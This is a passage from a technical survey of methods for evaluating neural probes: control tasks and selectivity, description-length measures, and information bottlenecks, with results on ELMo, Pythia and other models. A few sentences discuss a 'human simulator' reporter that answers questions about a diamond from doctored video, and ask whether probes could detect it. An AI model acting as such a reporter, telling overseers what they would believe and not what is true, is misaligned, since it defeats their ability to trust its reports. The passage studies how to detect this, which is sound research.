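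The table gives the results for both tasks. Each cell contains real accuracy, control accuracy and selectivity, in that order.

| Task and probe | Default | Dropout of 0.4 | Limits chosen with the control task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2 / 71.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 67.3 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 64.0 / 33.0 |
| Tags, one hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 93.4 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 80.6 / 16.6 |
| Tags, two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 94.1 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 81.7 / 15.4 |
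| Parents, bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 73.7 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 83.1 / 7.9 |
| Parents, one hidden layer | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 93.1 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 |
| Parents, two hidden layers | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 93.5 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 89.8 / 3.0 |

When predicting parents, the probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on random rules than on real grammar, partly because this control task requires less memorization. Storing one of three rules takes 1.58 bits per word type, while storing a tag can take up to 5.49 bits. A selectivity of 6 points on parents therefore isn't equivalent to one of 6 points on tags, and researchers should compare selectivities only within a task.

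The hidden layer's gain on the real task was also larger here, at 3.3 points over the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang infer that ELMo holds some information about sentence structure that a bilinear probe can't extract, and they accept that a researcher might choose a less selective probe to extract it.

### Limiting the probe

They then tried five ways of restraining a probe, or six if a narrower hidden layer and a narrower linear probe count separately:

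- Size. They cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to as few as 2, and forced the linear probes to pass everything through a similarly small number of intermediate values. This worked well. With 10 hidden units, the tagging probe lost 0.1 points of accuracy and its selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6.
- Training data. They cut the 39,832 training sentences to 4,000 and then 400. This made tagging probes more selective, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a separate tag for every word. On parents, it cost too much real accuracy.
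- Weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The right strength gave accurate and selective probes, especially on parents, but nothing indicated in advance what the right strength would be.
- Early stopping, which ends training after a fixed number of steps. It made little difference on tags, though it helped the hidden-layer probes on parents.
- Dropout, which sets randomly chosen inputs and hidden units to zero during training.

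Dropout was the most popular restraint on probes at the time but the least reliable. At a rate of 0.4, it made both hidden-layer tagging probes less selective, probably because a wide hidden layer can store the same association in many units. It did help the bilinear probe, raising its selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7. (Hewitt and Liang's text gives 16.7 as the default figure, but their table lists it for the dropout run.) Hewitt and Liang also write that their hand-picked limits beat dropout in every case, but their table contradicts this for the bilinear probe, where their chosen weight decay reached a selectivity of only 7.9.

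These experiments do support the practical conclusion that the usual probes were much larger than necessary. A tagging probe with 10 hidden units and about 10,500 weights was almost as accurate as the usual one, which has more than a million weights.

### Comparing layers and checkpoints

Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 versus 26.0). Several groups had already found the difference in accuracy, which naturally suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better, but the difference in selectivity does not support that conclusion.

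Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control accuracy, which fell from 71.2% on the first layer to 65.2% on the second, ten times the fall in real accuracy. Word identity was harder to read from the second layer, which is further from the input, so probes on the first layer may have scored higher just because they could look up more words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* adds that the result reopens the question of which layer is better but doesn't confirm this explanation.

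The comparison also changes how to read the untrained baseline, which has ELMo's word vectors and random later layers. With a one-hidden-layer probe, tagging accuracy was nearly the same on this baseline (97.1%) as on ELMo's second layer (97.0%), but control accuracy was 95.5% on the baseline and 88.2% on the second layer. The probe tagged equally well from the second layer with less access to word identity, so it probably used something that ELMo had learned. Tagging accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

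When the probes predicted parents, selectivity on the untrained network was negative, at −4.3 for the bilinear probe and −9.0 for the probe with one hidden layer. It was easier to identify words from the network's activations than to extract grammatical structure. A negative score like this is as much a reason for caution about the base model's activations as about the probe.

The same ambiguity arises when researchers follow one model through its training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) probed 19 checkpoints of two language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, for 12 properties such as part of speech and named-entity type, and used selectivity to measure how readable each property was. A rise in selectivity between checkpoints can mean that the property has become easier to read or that word identity has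 become harder to read, so researchers need to plot accuracy on the real and control tasks separately.

Wang and colleagues also put control tasks to a new use. They wanted to know when training puts pressure on the directions in activation space that a probe reads. At each checkpoint, they computed the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to its activations, and found the share π of its squared length that lies in the probe's k directions out of d. Random directions would capture k/d on average, so they define

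engagement = log₂(π / (k/d))

and subtract the engagement of a probe trained on the control task. They call the result Concept Energy. When they trained part-of-speech probes on between a quarter and a sixty-fourth of the data, peak engagement rose to between 1.7 and 3.1 times its value with all the data. Peak Concept Energy stayed between 0.98 and 1.14 times its value. Subtracting the control removed most of an error that came from fitting the probes badly.

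The first peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. But when Wang and colleagues instead used the point where half of a property's total Concept Energy had accumulated, the energy came first for only 4 of the 12 in each model.

### Computation that a control task misses

Random labels test a probe's ability to memorize, but a probe can also compute the answer itself, as the parity example shows. Suppose every 20-bit string is a word type with a random label, 0 or 1, and all the test strings occurred in training. The four probes that predict parity perfectly then score as follows.

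| Probe | Parity | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the parity unit in B | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Fixed program that finds the parity of all 20 bits in A | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Learns which bits in A to include, then finds their parity | 100% | just over 50% | just under 50 |
| Stores the answer for every string in A | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The control task detects stored answers. But the fixed program does the entire computation and still gets the same score as the probe that copies a finished answer, because it cannot store random labels. The probe that learns which bits to include does almost as well. It can choose among about a million subsets of the bits, and even the best subset would match a random labelling of all the strings less than 51% of the time. With two equally common labels, 50 points is the highest selectivity any probe can be expected to reach, so a researcher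 who relied on selectivity would rate the fixed program as an ideal probe.

Hewitt and Liang may have seen a mild case of such computation in their own tagging probes. They compared the mistakes of ten linear probes with those of ten probes that had a hidden layer. The probes with a hidden layer were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases, but they often tagged singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden layer detected a sign of plurality and a sign of a proper name separately, then combined them into a tag that ELMo's activations didn't support. If so, the probe applied a rule of its own, and assigning random labels to individual words isn't designed to detect such rules.

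A human simulator is a more serious case. Knowing how people judge visible evidence would not help it predict arbitrary labels, so it could be highly selective and still answer every question about the diamond from the doctored video.

### Changing the base model or the meaning of the labels

A researcher can detect a probe's own computation by keeping the task and changing the base model. In the parity example, an untrained model might provide only the 20 bits, as in A, while the trained model provides B. The copying probe scores 100% only on B, but the fixed program scores 100% on both, so its success is not evidence about the effect of training.

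The comparison works only if both models preserve the input in an equally readable form. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network made words easier to identify than ELMo did, so it was too strong a baseline for tagging. An untrained network that scrambled the 20 bits would be too weak a baseline, because the fixed program would fail on it and the comparison would wrongly attribute the program's computation to the trained model.

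*Refit the Probe* describes a variation in which both models are trained. The inputs were strings with two types of bracket. One group of small transformers learned to predict which type of bracket had to close next, and another learned to predict how many brackets were open. The paper then tested whether linear probes could read the type of the next bracket to close from both groups. The test strings were balanced so that bracket counts and the last four symbols did not help predict that type.

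At the third of four layers, the probes were 96.1% accurate on the models that had learned about bracket types and 54.3% on those that had learned to count. The gap remained when the probes had a hidden layer. Since the inputs and the probes were the same, the difference must have come from what the base models did with the inputs. But this difference doesn't show that the probes computed nothing, because a model that only counts doesn't need to keep bracket types readable, and a probe would need those types to work out the answer.

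In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) keep the base model and change what the labels mean. They trained a language model on small programs that steer a robot around a grid, and trained probes to predict the robot's state partway through a program. The program's text determines that state, so a probe could in principle compute it by following the commands itself.

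To test for this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands different meanings, so that "turn left" might mean "turn right". They worked out where the robot would be under these meanings and trained new probes to predict this from the same activations. If the activations held only a record of the commands and the probe did the interpreting, a new probe should learn the new meanings about as well as the original probe learned the old ones. The new probes did worse, which suggests that the base model had done some of the interpreting under the original meanings.

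Unlike random labels, the new labels follow rules, so a probe that can compute has a fair chance of learning them. In the parity example, the new labels would be the parity of a different set of bits. The probe that learns which bits to include would score 100% on both the old and new labels, revealing that it does its own computation. The copying probe would drop to 50%, because B has no unit for the new answer. But the fixed program would also drop to 50%, because it can only compute the parity of all 20 bits. Changing the meaning of the labels therefore detects a probe's own computation only if the probe can adapt to the new meaning as easily as to the old one, and a reporter with a built-in model of human judgement might not.

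### Choosing what the random labels depend on

Hewitt and Liang tied their random labels to words because words were the obvious shortcut in tagging, but other tasks have other shortcuts. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied activations from models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied the activations at one token of this reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then used a linear probe to predict this outcome from the activations.

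Activations from early in the reasoning led to right answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well by decoding a token's position and predicting the usual outcome there. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore used two controls. One gives each position a fixed random label, which a probe can predict only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real outcomes among tokens at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any link between the outcomes and the question.

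Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probe averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 for the control with random labels for positions and 0.552 for the shuffled control. The real probe beat the shuffled control on every task, both for this model and for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Position therefore explains little of the result, but the controls don't cover every shortcut. Activations at certain words, such as those stating a result, might lead to right answers more often wherever the words occur. A probe could then learn a list of such words and still beat both controls.

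Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, chose not to use control tasks. They trained linear probes to predict how many times a given letter occurs in a word, and tested them only on words that did not occur in training. They argue that this makes control tasks unnecessary, because a memorised count would not help a probe on a new word. The formula for the ceiling partly supports this argument, since with no shared words, s is zero and every probe scores at chance on the control task.

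Words that are new to the probe can still share tokens with words it was trained on. In one of Datta and colleagues' settings, the probe received the activations at a word's last token. If "kindness" and "darkness" both end in the token "ness", a probe that has memorised "two s's" for that token will get both right. Training the probe on random labels assigned to each last token would show how well it can do this. In another of their settings, the tokens were new too, which rules out this shortcut. Datta and colleagues also point out that a linear probe has little capacity to memorise, but Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned random tags well enough to get 71.2% right.

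Some studies use random labels even though the test inputs are new, and their controls measure something else. *Refit the Probe* reports such a control for models that track the parity of a string as they read it. The control gave each string another string's labels, so only position could help predict a test string's labels. Control accuracy was between 49.8% and 50.2%, compared with at least 99.97% for the real probes.

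A probe that had memorised its entire training set would also have scored 50% on this control, because the memorised labels wouldn't apply to new strings. A probe that computed parity itself would have scored the same. The low control score shows only that position didn't reveal the labels. The success of linear probes at reading the parity is better evidence that the base models computed it.

Such a control can still reveal that a scoring rule is too lenient. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, trained probes with a hidden layer to predict answers to simple questions, such as the colour of an object or the first letter of a word, from the activations of six language models. The probes were tested on new inputs, and a prediction counted as correct if the right answer was among the probe's top ten. On colours, the probes scored between 82% and 88%. Control probes, trained with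 the answers shuffled among the objects, scored between 88% and 99%. There are few common colours, so a list of the ten most frequent nearly always includes the right one, and without the control Nadaf would have mistakenly counted the probes as successful on all six models.

Selectivity was negative here because there were few possible answers. The cause was different in Hewitt and Liang's untrained network, where words were easy to identify. Negative selectivity also doesn't show that the colours were absent from the activations. Nadaf required a selectivity of at least 5 points, so where the control scored 99%, even a perfect probe would have failed. Three of the five cases that Nadaf lists as unreadable by every method tried are colour tasks. A stricter test for these, such as counting only the probe's first choice, would be more informative. The first-letter task left room for a difference,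 and for one version of Gemma-2-9B, the real probe scored 91.2% and the control 34.6%.

### Control tasks for causal methods

Researchers have also applied the idea to methods that change a model's activations. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) benchmarks such methods on grammatical tasks. One of them, distributed alignment search, looks for a direction in the activations that controls a choice, such as whether the next verb is singular or plural. It trains the direction so that copying the activations' component along it from one sentence to another switches the model's prediction.

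The search trains on the model's output, so it might find a direction that forces a switch the model would never make by itself. To test for this, Arora and colleagues keep the sentence pairs but replace the two expected continuations with arbitrary words. If the search can make the model switch between these just as easily, its success on the real continuations reflects the power of the search. Selectivity is the effect on the real continuations minus the effect on the arbitrary ones.

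## Description length as a charge on what the probe learns

Selectivity is a difference between two accuracies, and both change with the size of the probe and the number of labels it learns from. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead count the bits needed to convey the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to convey the probe. A probe that has stored thousands of separate facts takes more bits to convey than one with a simple rule, even if the two are equally accurate.

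### Sending labels to someone who has the activations

Suppose a sender has n activations and their labels, while a receiver has only the activations. If the two have already agreed on a probe p, the sender can transmit the labels in

−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits, plus at most one bit for the whole list. This is the probe's total cross-entropy, so a probe that predicts well also compresses well. If they have no probe, they can use the uniform code, which treats all K possible labels as equally likely and costs n log₂ K bits. For 1,000 binary labels, that is 1,000 bits.

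The receiver can't train a probe without the labels, so the sender has to convey the probe too. The obvious way is a two-part code, which sends the weights and then the labels. At the usual 32 bits per weight, a probe with a million weights would take 32 million bits. The part-of-speech labels in Voita and Titov's main experiment take only about 5.1 million bits under the uniform code, so the sender would do better to send them that way, without a probe. Voita and Titov use two codes that need fewer bits than the two-part code.

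### The online code

In the online code, the sender and receiver agree beforehand on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and its training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of labels with the uniform code. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode the third block, and so on. The receiver can reproduce every probe along the way, so the sender never transmits a single weight. The total is

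L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pₛ(labels in block s + 1 | their activations)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, pₛ is the probe trained on the first s blocks, and the sum runs over all blocks but the last.

Suppose 1,000 binary labels are split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. On a real task, the probe learns the pattern quickly. On a control task, it has to memorize a label for each word, so it can't predict the label of a word that hasn't appeared yet.

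| Block | Labels | Real task, bits per label | Real task, bits | Control task, bits per label | Control task, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.9 | 180 |
| 4 | 600 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.5 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 250 | | 680 |

Suppose that each probe, after training on all 1,000 labels, fits them at 0.1 bits per label. A receiver who had the final probe from the start would need only 100 bits for the labels. Voita and Titov interpret the rest of the online code as the bits needed to describe the probe, which come to 150 for the real task and 580 for the control task. By this measure, the control-task probe had to learn almost four times as much to fit its labels equally well.

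### The variational code and noisy weights

The other code does transmit the weights, but imprecisely. It goes back to Hinton and van Camp's 1993 paper, *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. If a weight could be 0.4 or 0.6 without much effect on the predictions, sending its third decimal place wastes bits. Hinton and van Camp therefore describe each weight by a probability distribution, with a mean and some noise around it, and show how to transmit noisy weights in fewer bits than exact ones.

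The sender and receiver first agree on a prior distribution α for the weights. Training then gives the sender a narrower distribution β. The transmission has four steps:

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick one exact value w from β, rounded to a very fine interval t.
2. The sender transmits w with a code based on the prior, which costs −log₂(α(w)t) bits.
3. The sender transmits the labels, using the probe with these exact weights.
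4. The receiver now has the activations and the labels, so the receiver can run the same training and obtain β. From β and w, the receiver can work out which random bits the sender used in step 1. There were −log₂(β(w)t) of them.

Those random bits could have been any message the sender wanted to get across, so the receiver has got them for free and they come off the bill. Hinton and van Camp call this the "bits back" argument. (Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the idea to Wallace in 1990.) The rounding interval cancels, and the net cost of the weight is log₂(β(w)/α(w)), which averages out to the KL divergence of β from α. The whole code therefore costs

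L_var = KL(β‖α) + average over weights θ drawn from β of [−Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Suppose the prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training gives a weight a mean of 0.5. If the weight's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the weight adds 6.1 bits to the description length. If the standard deviation is 0.5, it adds 0.64 bits. A weight whose distribution matches the prior adds nothing, and the probe has learned nothing about it. More noise also makes the predictions worse, which raises the second term, so training settles on a noise level for each weight that balances the two terms. Noise on the probe's weights limits what the probe learns, unlike noise on the activations, which would limit the information it receives.

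Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours removing whole units, so training also prunes the probe. They point out that two of Hewitt and Liang's manual constraints, smaller probes and fewer training sentences, indirectly accounted for description length. A small probe has a short variational code, and a probe that learns from few examples has a short online code.

### Real and random tags on ELMo

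Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units, one of the least selective in the original study. Each cell gives the figure for real tags, then the figure for random tags, with code lengths in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, % | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
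| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This makes sense because a word's random tag never changes, while its real tag sometimes depends on context that layer 0 doesn't include. But the random tags needed 64% more bits under the variational code and 75% more under the online code. Real tags need fewer bits because they follow patterns that many words share, so the probe can learn them without storing every word separately. Voita and Titov describe the layer 0 code for random tags as twice as long as the code for real tags, which overstates the gap. On the other layers, it was five to six times as long.

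The pruned probes show the same difference. Each started with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and the table shows how many inputs and hidden units remained after training.

| ELMo layer | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 406, 33, 49 | 427, 214, 137 |
| 1 | 664, 55, 35 | 824, 272, 260 |
| 2 | 750, 75, 41 | 815, 308, 481 |

Hewitt and Liang found by manual search that a tagging probe needs only a few hidden units. Here the training procedure removed over 90% of the probe's hidden units without a preset number to keep.

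Voita and Titov also varied the probe, using one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units each. On layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags in 8 of the 10 settings, but the code for random tags was longer in all 10. The code length for real tags hardly changed across settings, while the length for random tags varied more. On layer 1, for example, the online code for real tags stayed between 87,000 and 96,000 bits, but the one for random tags ranged from 477,000 bits with a wide probe to 790,000 with a narrow one. A narrow probe can't store all the random tags, so the sender has to keep correcting its predictions. Random tags therefore have the longer code across settings, though the size of the gap varies.

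Changing the random seed reversed the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2. With one seed their accuracies were 97.48% and 97.31%, and with another they were 97.38% and 97.48%. Code length was shorter for layer 1 with all five seeds that Voita and Titov tried.

That result is reliable, but like Hewitt and Liang's accuracies, it doesn't show which layer represents parts of speech better. Random tags also had a shorter code on layer 1 than on layer 2 (470,000 bits versus 612,000), so the probe may again have done better on layer 1 by looking words up.

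### Untrained networks

Voita and Titov ran a second comparison, on seven labelling tasks, between a trained ELMo and a copy with random weights above the word vectors. For parts of speech, the online code needed 462,000 bits to transmit the labels given the word vectors, 294,000 given the untrained network's first layer and 192,000 given the trained network's. Compared with the word vectors, the untrained layer, which mixes in context at random, therefore saved 62% as many bits as the trained layer did, and 77% as many under the variational code. The probes on the two layers were 95.7% and 97.8% accurate, a gap of only 2.1 points, but the probe on the untrained layer made nearly twice as many errors.

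Voita and Titov write that codes were longer for the untrained network, as expected, but their table has an exception. For coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code on layer 2 was slightly longer for the trained network (56,800 bits versus 54,300). The online code was shorter for the trained network.

Later work shows why the untrained baseline matters. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used the online code to measure how easily a probe could predict a person's gender from the activations of BERT, RoBERTa and similar models given that person's biography. At a layer near the end, activations from untrained copies compressed the gender labels better than those from the trained models. In the final layer, the trained models' activations gave the best compression of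 all. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that the models first suppress gender information and then rebuild it. The code lengths support a weaker claim, that gender became harder for this probe to extract and then easier again.

### How tight the codes are

Every code gives only an upper limit on the shortest possible description, and the limit can be loose. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared the two codes on whole image classifiers, with these results in thousands of bits:

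| Images | Uniform code | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 199 | 22.2 | 4.1 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 166 | 89.0 | 45.3 |

The variational code did badly even though its training minimises this quantity. It is longer than the ideal Bayesian code by the KL divergence between the noise distribution β and the true posterior over weights. Independent Gaussian noise on each weight may approximate that posterior poorly, the optimisation may be imperfect, or the ideal Bayesian code may itself be long. Blier and Ollivier left the question open. Voita and Titov found no such gap on ELMo, where the variational code was usually the shorter of the two, and they suspect the earlier result came from the particular variational method.

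The online code has a different weakness. A large model trained on very few labels can make confident mistakes, and the labels it gets wrong then take more bits to send than they would under the uniform code. One of Blier and Ollivier's networks predicted new CIFAR-10 labels better than the uniform code after 1,000 examples, but its total code length didn't catch up with the uniform code's until 5,000. Blier and Ollivier shortened the code by letting the sender switch between models, or between copies of one model that had trained for different lengths of time.

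There is also a question about the 150 and 580 bits in the worked example. The sender transmits only labels, so it isn't obvious that any part of the online code measures the probe. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved a version of the claim. Under one condition,

expected (L_online − final training loss) ≥ I(labels; weights | inputs)

so the model cost is, on average, at least the information that the trained weights contain about the labels. The condition is that the final model gives the training labels at least as high a probability as someone could who knew the weights and the training procedure. It fails for models that underfit. It also fails under strong memorisation, when the weights almost identify the labels, and that is the case that matters most for probes. The damage there is limited, however, because the inequality can fall short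 by no more than the final training loss, which is small for a probe that has memorised its labels.

Yang and colleagues then trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10. The model cost had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error, while a direct estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of 0.08. Their formal bound on test error is much less useful because it includes the bits needed to specify which examples were in the training set. For training with a fixed random seed, these bits alone make the bound so loose that it allows a test error of 100%. The evidence linking high model cost to poor generalisation is therefore the correlation, which was measured on image networks, not probes.

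### Dependence on the number of labels and the learner

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that description length depends on how many labels the researcher has. If a probe's loss on new data is plotted against the number of labels it has learned from, the length of the online code is the area under the curve up to n labels. If the activations leave any uncertainty about the label, this area grows without limit as n grows, and which of two representations has the shorter code can change.

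They illustrate this with parity. One representation is the raw bits, and the other is a noisy copy of the answer. Suppose there are 20 bits and the copy is right 95% of the time. With the copy, each label takes 0.286 bits to send, however many labels are sent. With the raw bits, a learner that solves for the parity rule by Gaussian elimination needs 1 bit for each of 20 labels that it can't yet predict, and nothing afterwards. The noisy copy gives the shorter code up to about 70 labels, after which the raw bits do. At 1,000 labels, the total is 286 bits with the noisy copy and 20 with the raw bits.

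Whitney and colleagues found the same thing on ELMo. With 461 part-of-speech labels, layer 0 had the shortest code, and layer 1's was 14% longer. With 474,838 labels, layer 1 had the shortest code, and layer 0's was 76% longer.

Description length depends at least as much on the learner. In the parity example, the rule for representation A takes 20 bits to send if the sender and receiver have agreed to consider only parity functions. Suppose they have instead agreed on a neural probe trained by gradient descent. Shoshani and Shamir proved that such probes fail on longer strings, and if this one also fails on 20-bit strings, every label takes about 1 bit. A thousand labels then take about 1,000 bits, the same as with the uniform code, even though the activations and the rule have not changed.

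This affects how well the method can tell A from B, in which the base model has already computed the parity. With the neural probe, the difference is large because a probe on B quickly finds the unit that holds the answer. With a learner built for parity, A needs 20 bits and B needs the 4.4 bits that pick one of 21 units, and a difference of 16 bits would be too small to notice in any real dataset. With the fixed program that computes the parity of all 20 bits, A needs no bits and so has a shorter description length than B.

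Description length does not count anything the sender and receiver agree on in advance. It therefore works well as a penalty on what a probe learns from its labels, but not on what it starts with, such as a reporter's built-in model of human judgement.

### Surplus description length

Whitney and colleagues deal with the number of labels by fixing a target. The researcher chooses a tolerance ε, the loss at which the task counts as solved, and adds up only the loss above it:

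surplus = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), for i = 1, 2, 3, …

Here L(i) is the expected loss on new data of a probe trained on i labels. Once this loss falls to the tolerance ε, further labels add nothing to the measure unless the loss rises above ε again. The paper also proposes a simpler measure, the number of labels the probe needs to reach ε.

In the worked example with ε = 0.1, the real task has a surplus of 90 + 40 + 20 + 0 = 150 bits, and the probe needs 400 labels. For the control task the sum is 90 + 90 + 160 + 240 = 580 bits, but the loss on the last block is still 0.5, so the true surplus is at least 580 bits. Whitney and colleagues consider it an advantage that, with too few labels, their method returns a lower bound instead of a premature ranking.

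This happened on ELMo with 461 labels, where no layer reached a tolerance of 0.1. With 474,838 labels, layers 1 and 2 reached it, but layer 0 did not. Layer 2 had 2.6 times the surplus of layer 1, and layer 0 had more than 14 times as much.

The tolerance, ε, has to be at least as high as the uncertainty that the best possible predictor would leave. Below that level, the surplus is infinite for every probe. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw input and using its loss on held-out data as ε. The choice of ε can still change which representation ranks higher. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the noisy copy of the parity has an infinite surplus and the raw bits have a surplus of less than 20 bits. With a tolerance of 0.3 bits, the noisy copy has almost no surplus. The researcher makes this choice openly rather than leaving it to the size of the dataset, but the surplus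 still depends on the learner.

### Excess description length

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, want to know whether fine-tuning a language model brings out an ability it already had or teaches it a new one. Their measure also applies to probes. It subtracts what the final model would need to encode the same number of new examples:

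excess = L_online − n × L_test

where L_test is the final model's average loss on held-out data. The real task in the worked example has an excess of 250 − 1,000 × 0.1 = 150 bits, if the probe's loss on new data is also 0.1. No tolerance is needed, and a researcher can calculate the result from an ordinary training run and a test set.

The choice between training loss and test loss matters a lot for random labels. Suppose each of 1,000 labels is a separate coin toss. Blier and Ollivier proved that the chance of some program compressing such labels by more than 11 bits is below 1 in 1,000, so the online code takes about 1,000 bits. A large probe can memorise the labels, which brings its training loss to zero, so Voita and Titov's model cost is also about 1,000 bits. But memorising the labels doesn't help the probe predict new coin tosses, so the test loss is 1 bit per label and the excess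 is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0.

(A probe that memorises may also become overconfident on new inputs. Its test loss then rises above 1 bit and the excess is negative. The surplus of these labels is zero if the tolerance is 1 bit, and infinite if it is any lower.)

It would be a mistake to conclude that control tasks have zero excess. In a control task, every occurrence of a word has the same random label, so a stored label does help on new sentences. One of Donoway and colleagues' own toy models shows how much. A task consists of K equally common items, and a learner must see each item once to know its answer, which saves Δ bits every time the item comes up again. After n examples, the expected excess is approximately

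KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

Suppose the items are 400 words, each with a random binary label, so that Δ is 1 bit. After 1,000 examples, the online code is about 367 bits, the test loss is 0.082 bits per label, and the excess is 285 bits. With more examples, the excess approaches 400 bits, one for each word in the probe's table.

| 1,000 binary labels | Online code | Online code minus training loss | Excess |
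|---|---|---|---|
| Real task in the worked example | 250 | 150 | 150 |
| A new coin toss for every label | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| One coin toss for each of 400 words | 367 | 367 | 285 |

Excess description length thus includes memorised facts only if they are useful on new data. If a probe learns that "flour" is a noun, the measure includes that fact because it is useful. But the measure doesn't distinguish learning the fact from reading a tag that the base model computed. To tell these apart, a researcher still has to compare the real task with a control.

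Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected excess equals n times the difference between the average test loss during training and the final test loss. They also prove that it is never negative if no training step makes the model worse on new data on average, a condition that memorisation can break. It is never larger than the surplus measured against the best loss that the model class can achieve. If training approaches that best loss, the difference between the two quantities, divided by n, goes to zero, although the undivided difference may still grow. The excess depends on the training algorithm, which Donoway and colleagues consider desirable because algorithms differ in how efficiently they learn.

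Two of their other toy models bear on reporters. In one, a single label settles which of many rules is correct. Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to 1,024 rules, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" for a certain input. If the label is "yes", encoding it takes 10 bits and identifies the rule to use for every other input. A reporter that already contains many ways of answering might therefore need only a few labels to settle on one of them, and we could not tell which one from a low excess.

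In the other case, a rule applies to only a small share π of inputs and saves Δ bits on each, so it improves the result on new data by only about πΔ bits per example. If the direct translator and the human simulator disagreed on one input in a million, and each wrong answer added 20 bits to the code length, their code lengths would differ by 0.00002 bits per example, even if someone could supply the correct labels.

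## Variational information bottlenecks between activations and probe

An information bottleneck penalizes a probe for the information it receives from the activations, whereas description length penalizes it for what it learns from its labels. The researcher puts a noisy code between the activations and the part of the probe that predicts the label, then trains the code to support the prediction while carrying as few bits about the activations as possible. This is meant to keep that part of the probe from computing the label itself, because it receives little information beyond the label.

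### The objective and its two bounds

Let X be the activations, Y the label and Z the code. An encoder turns each x into a probability distribution p(z | x) and draws a code from it. A decoder then predicts the label from the code alone. Tishby and colleagues proposed the objective in 1999, which is to maximise

I(Z; Y) − β I(Z; X)

The trade-off weight β sets how much information about the label each extra bit about the activations must add to improve the objective. With β = 0.1, it must add more than 0.1 bits.

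Nobody can compute these two quantities directly for a neural network, so *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaces each with a bound that ordinary training can optimize.

The information about the label gets a floor. The true probabilities p(y | z) are unknown, so the decoder supplies its own, q(y | z). As with any probe, subtracting its cross-entropy from the label's entropy gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

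I(Z; Y) ≥ H(Y) − E[−log₂ q(y | z)]

H(Y) is fixed, so lowering the decoder's cross-entropy raises the floor.

The information about the activations gets a ceiling. By definition,

I(Z; X) = E[log₂ (p(z | x) / p(z))]

where p(z) is the overall distribution of codes, averaged over all possible activations. That average is too expensive to compute at every step, so Alemi and colleagues put a fixed reference distribution r(z) in its place. The substitution adds a KL divergence:

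E[KL(p(z | x) ‖ r(z))] = I(Z; X) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)) ≥ I(Z; X)

Together, the two bounds give a loss to minimise:

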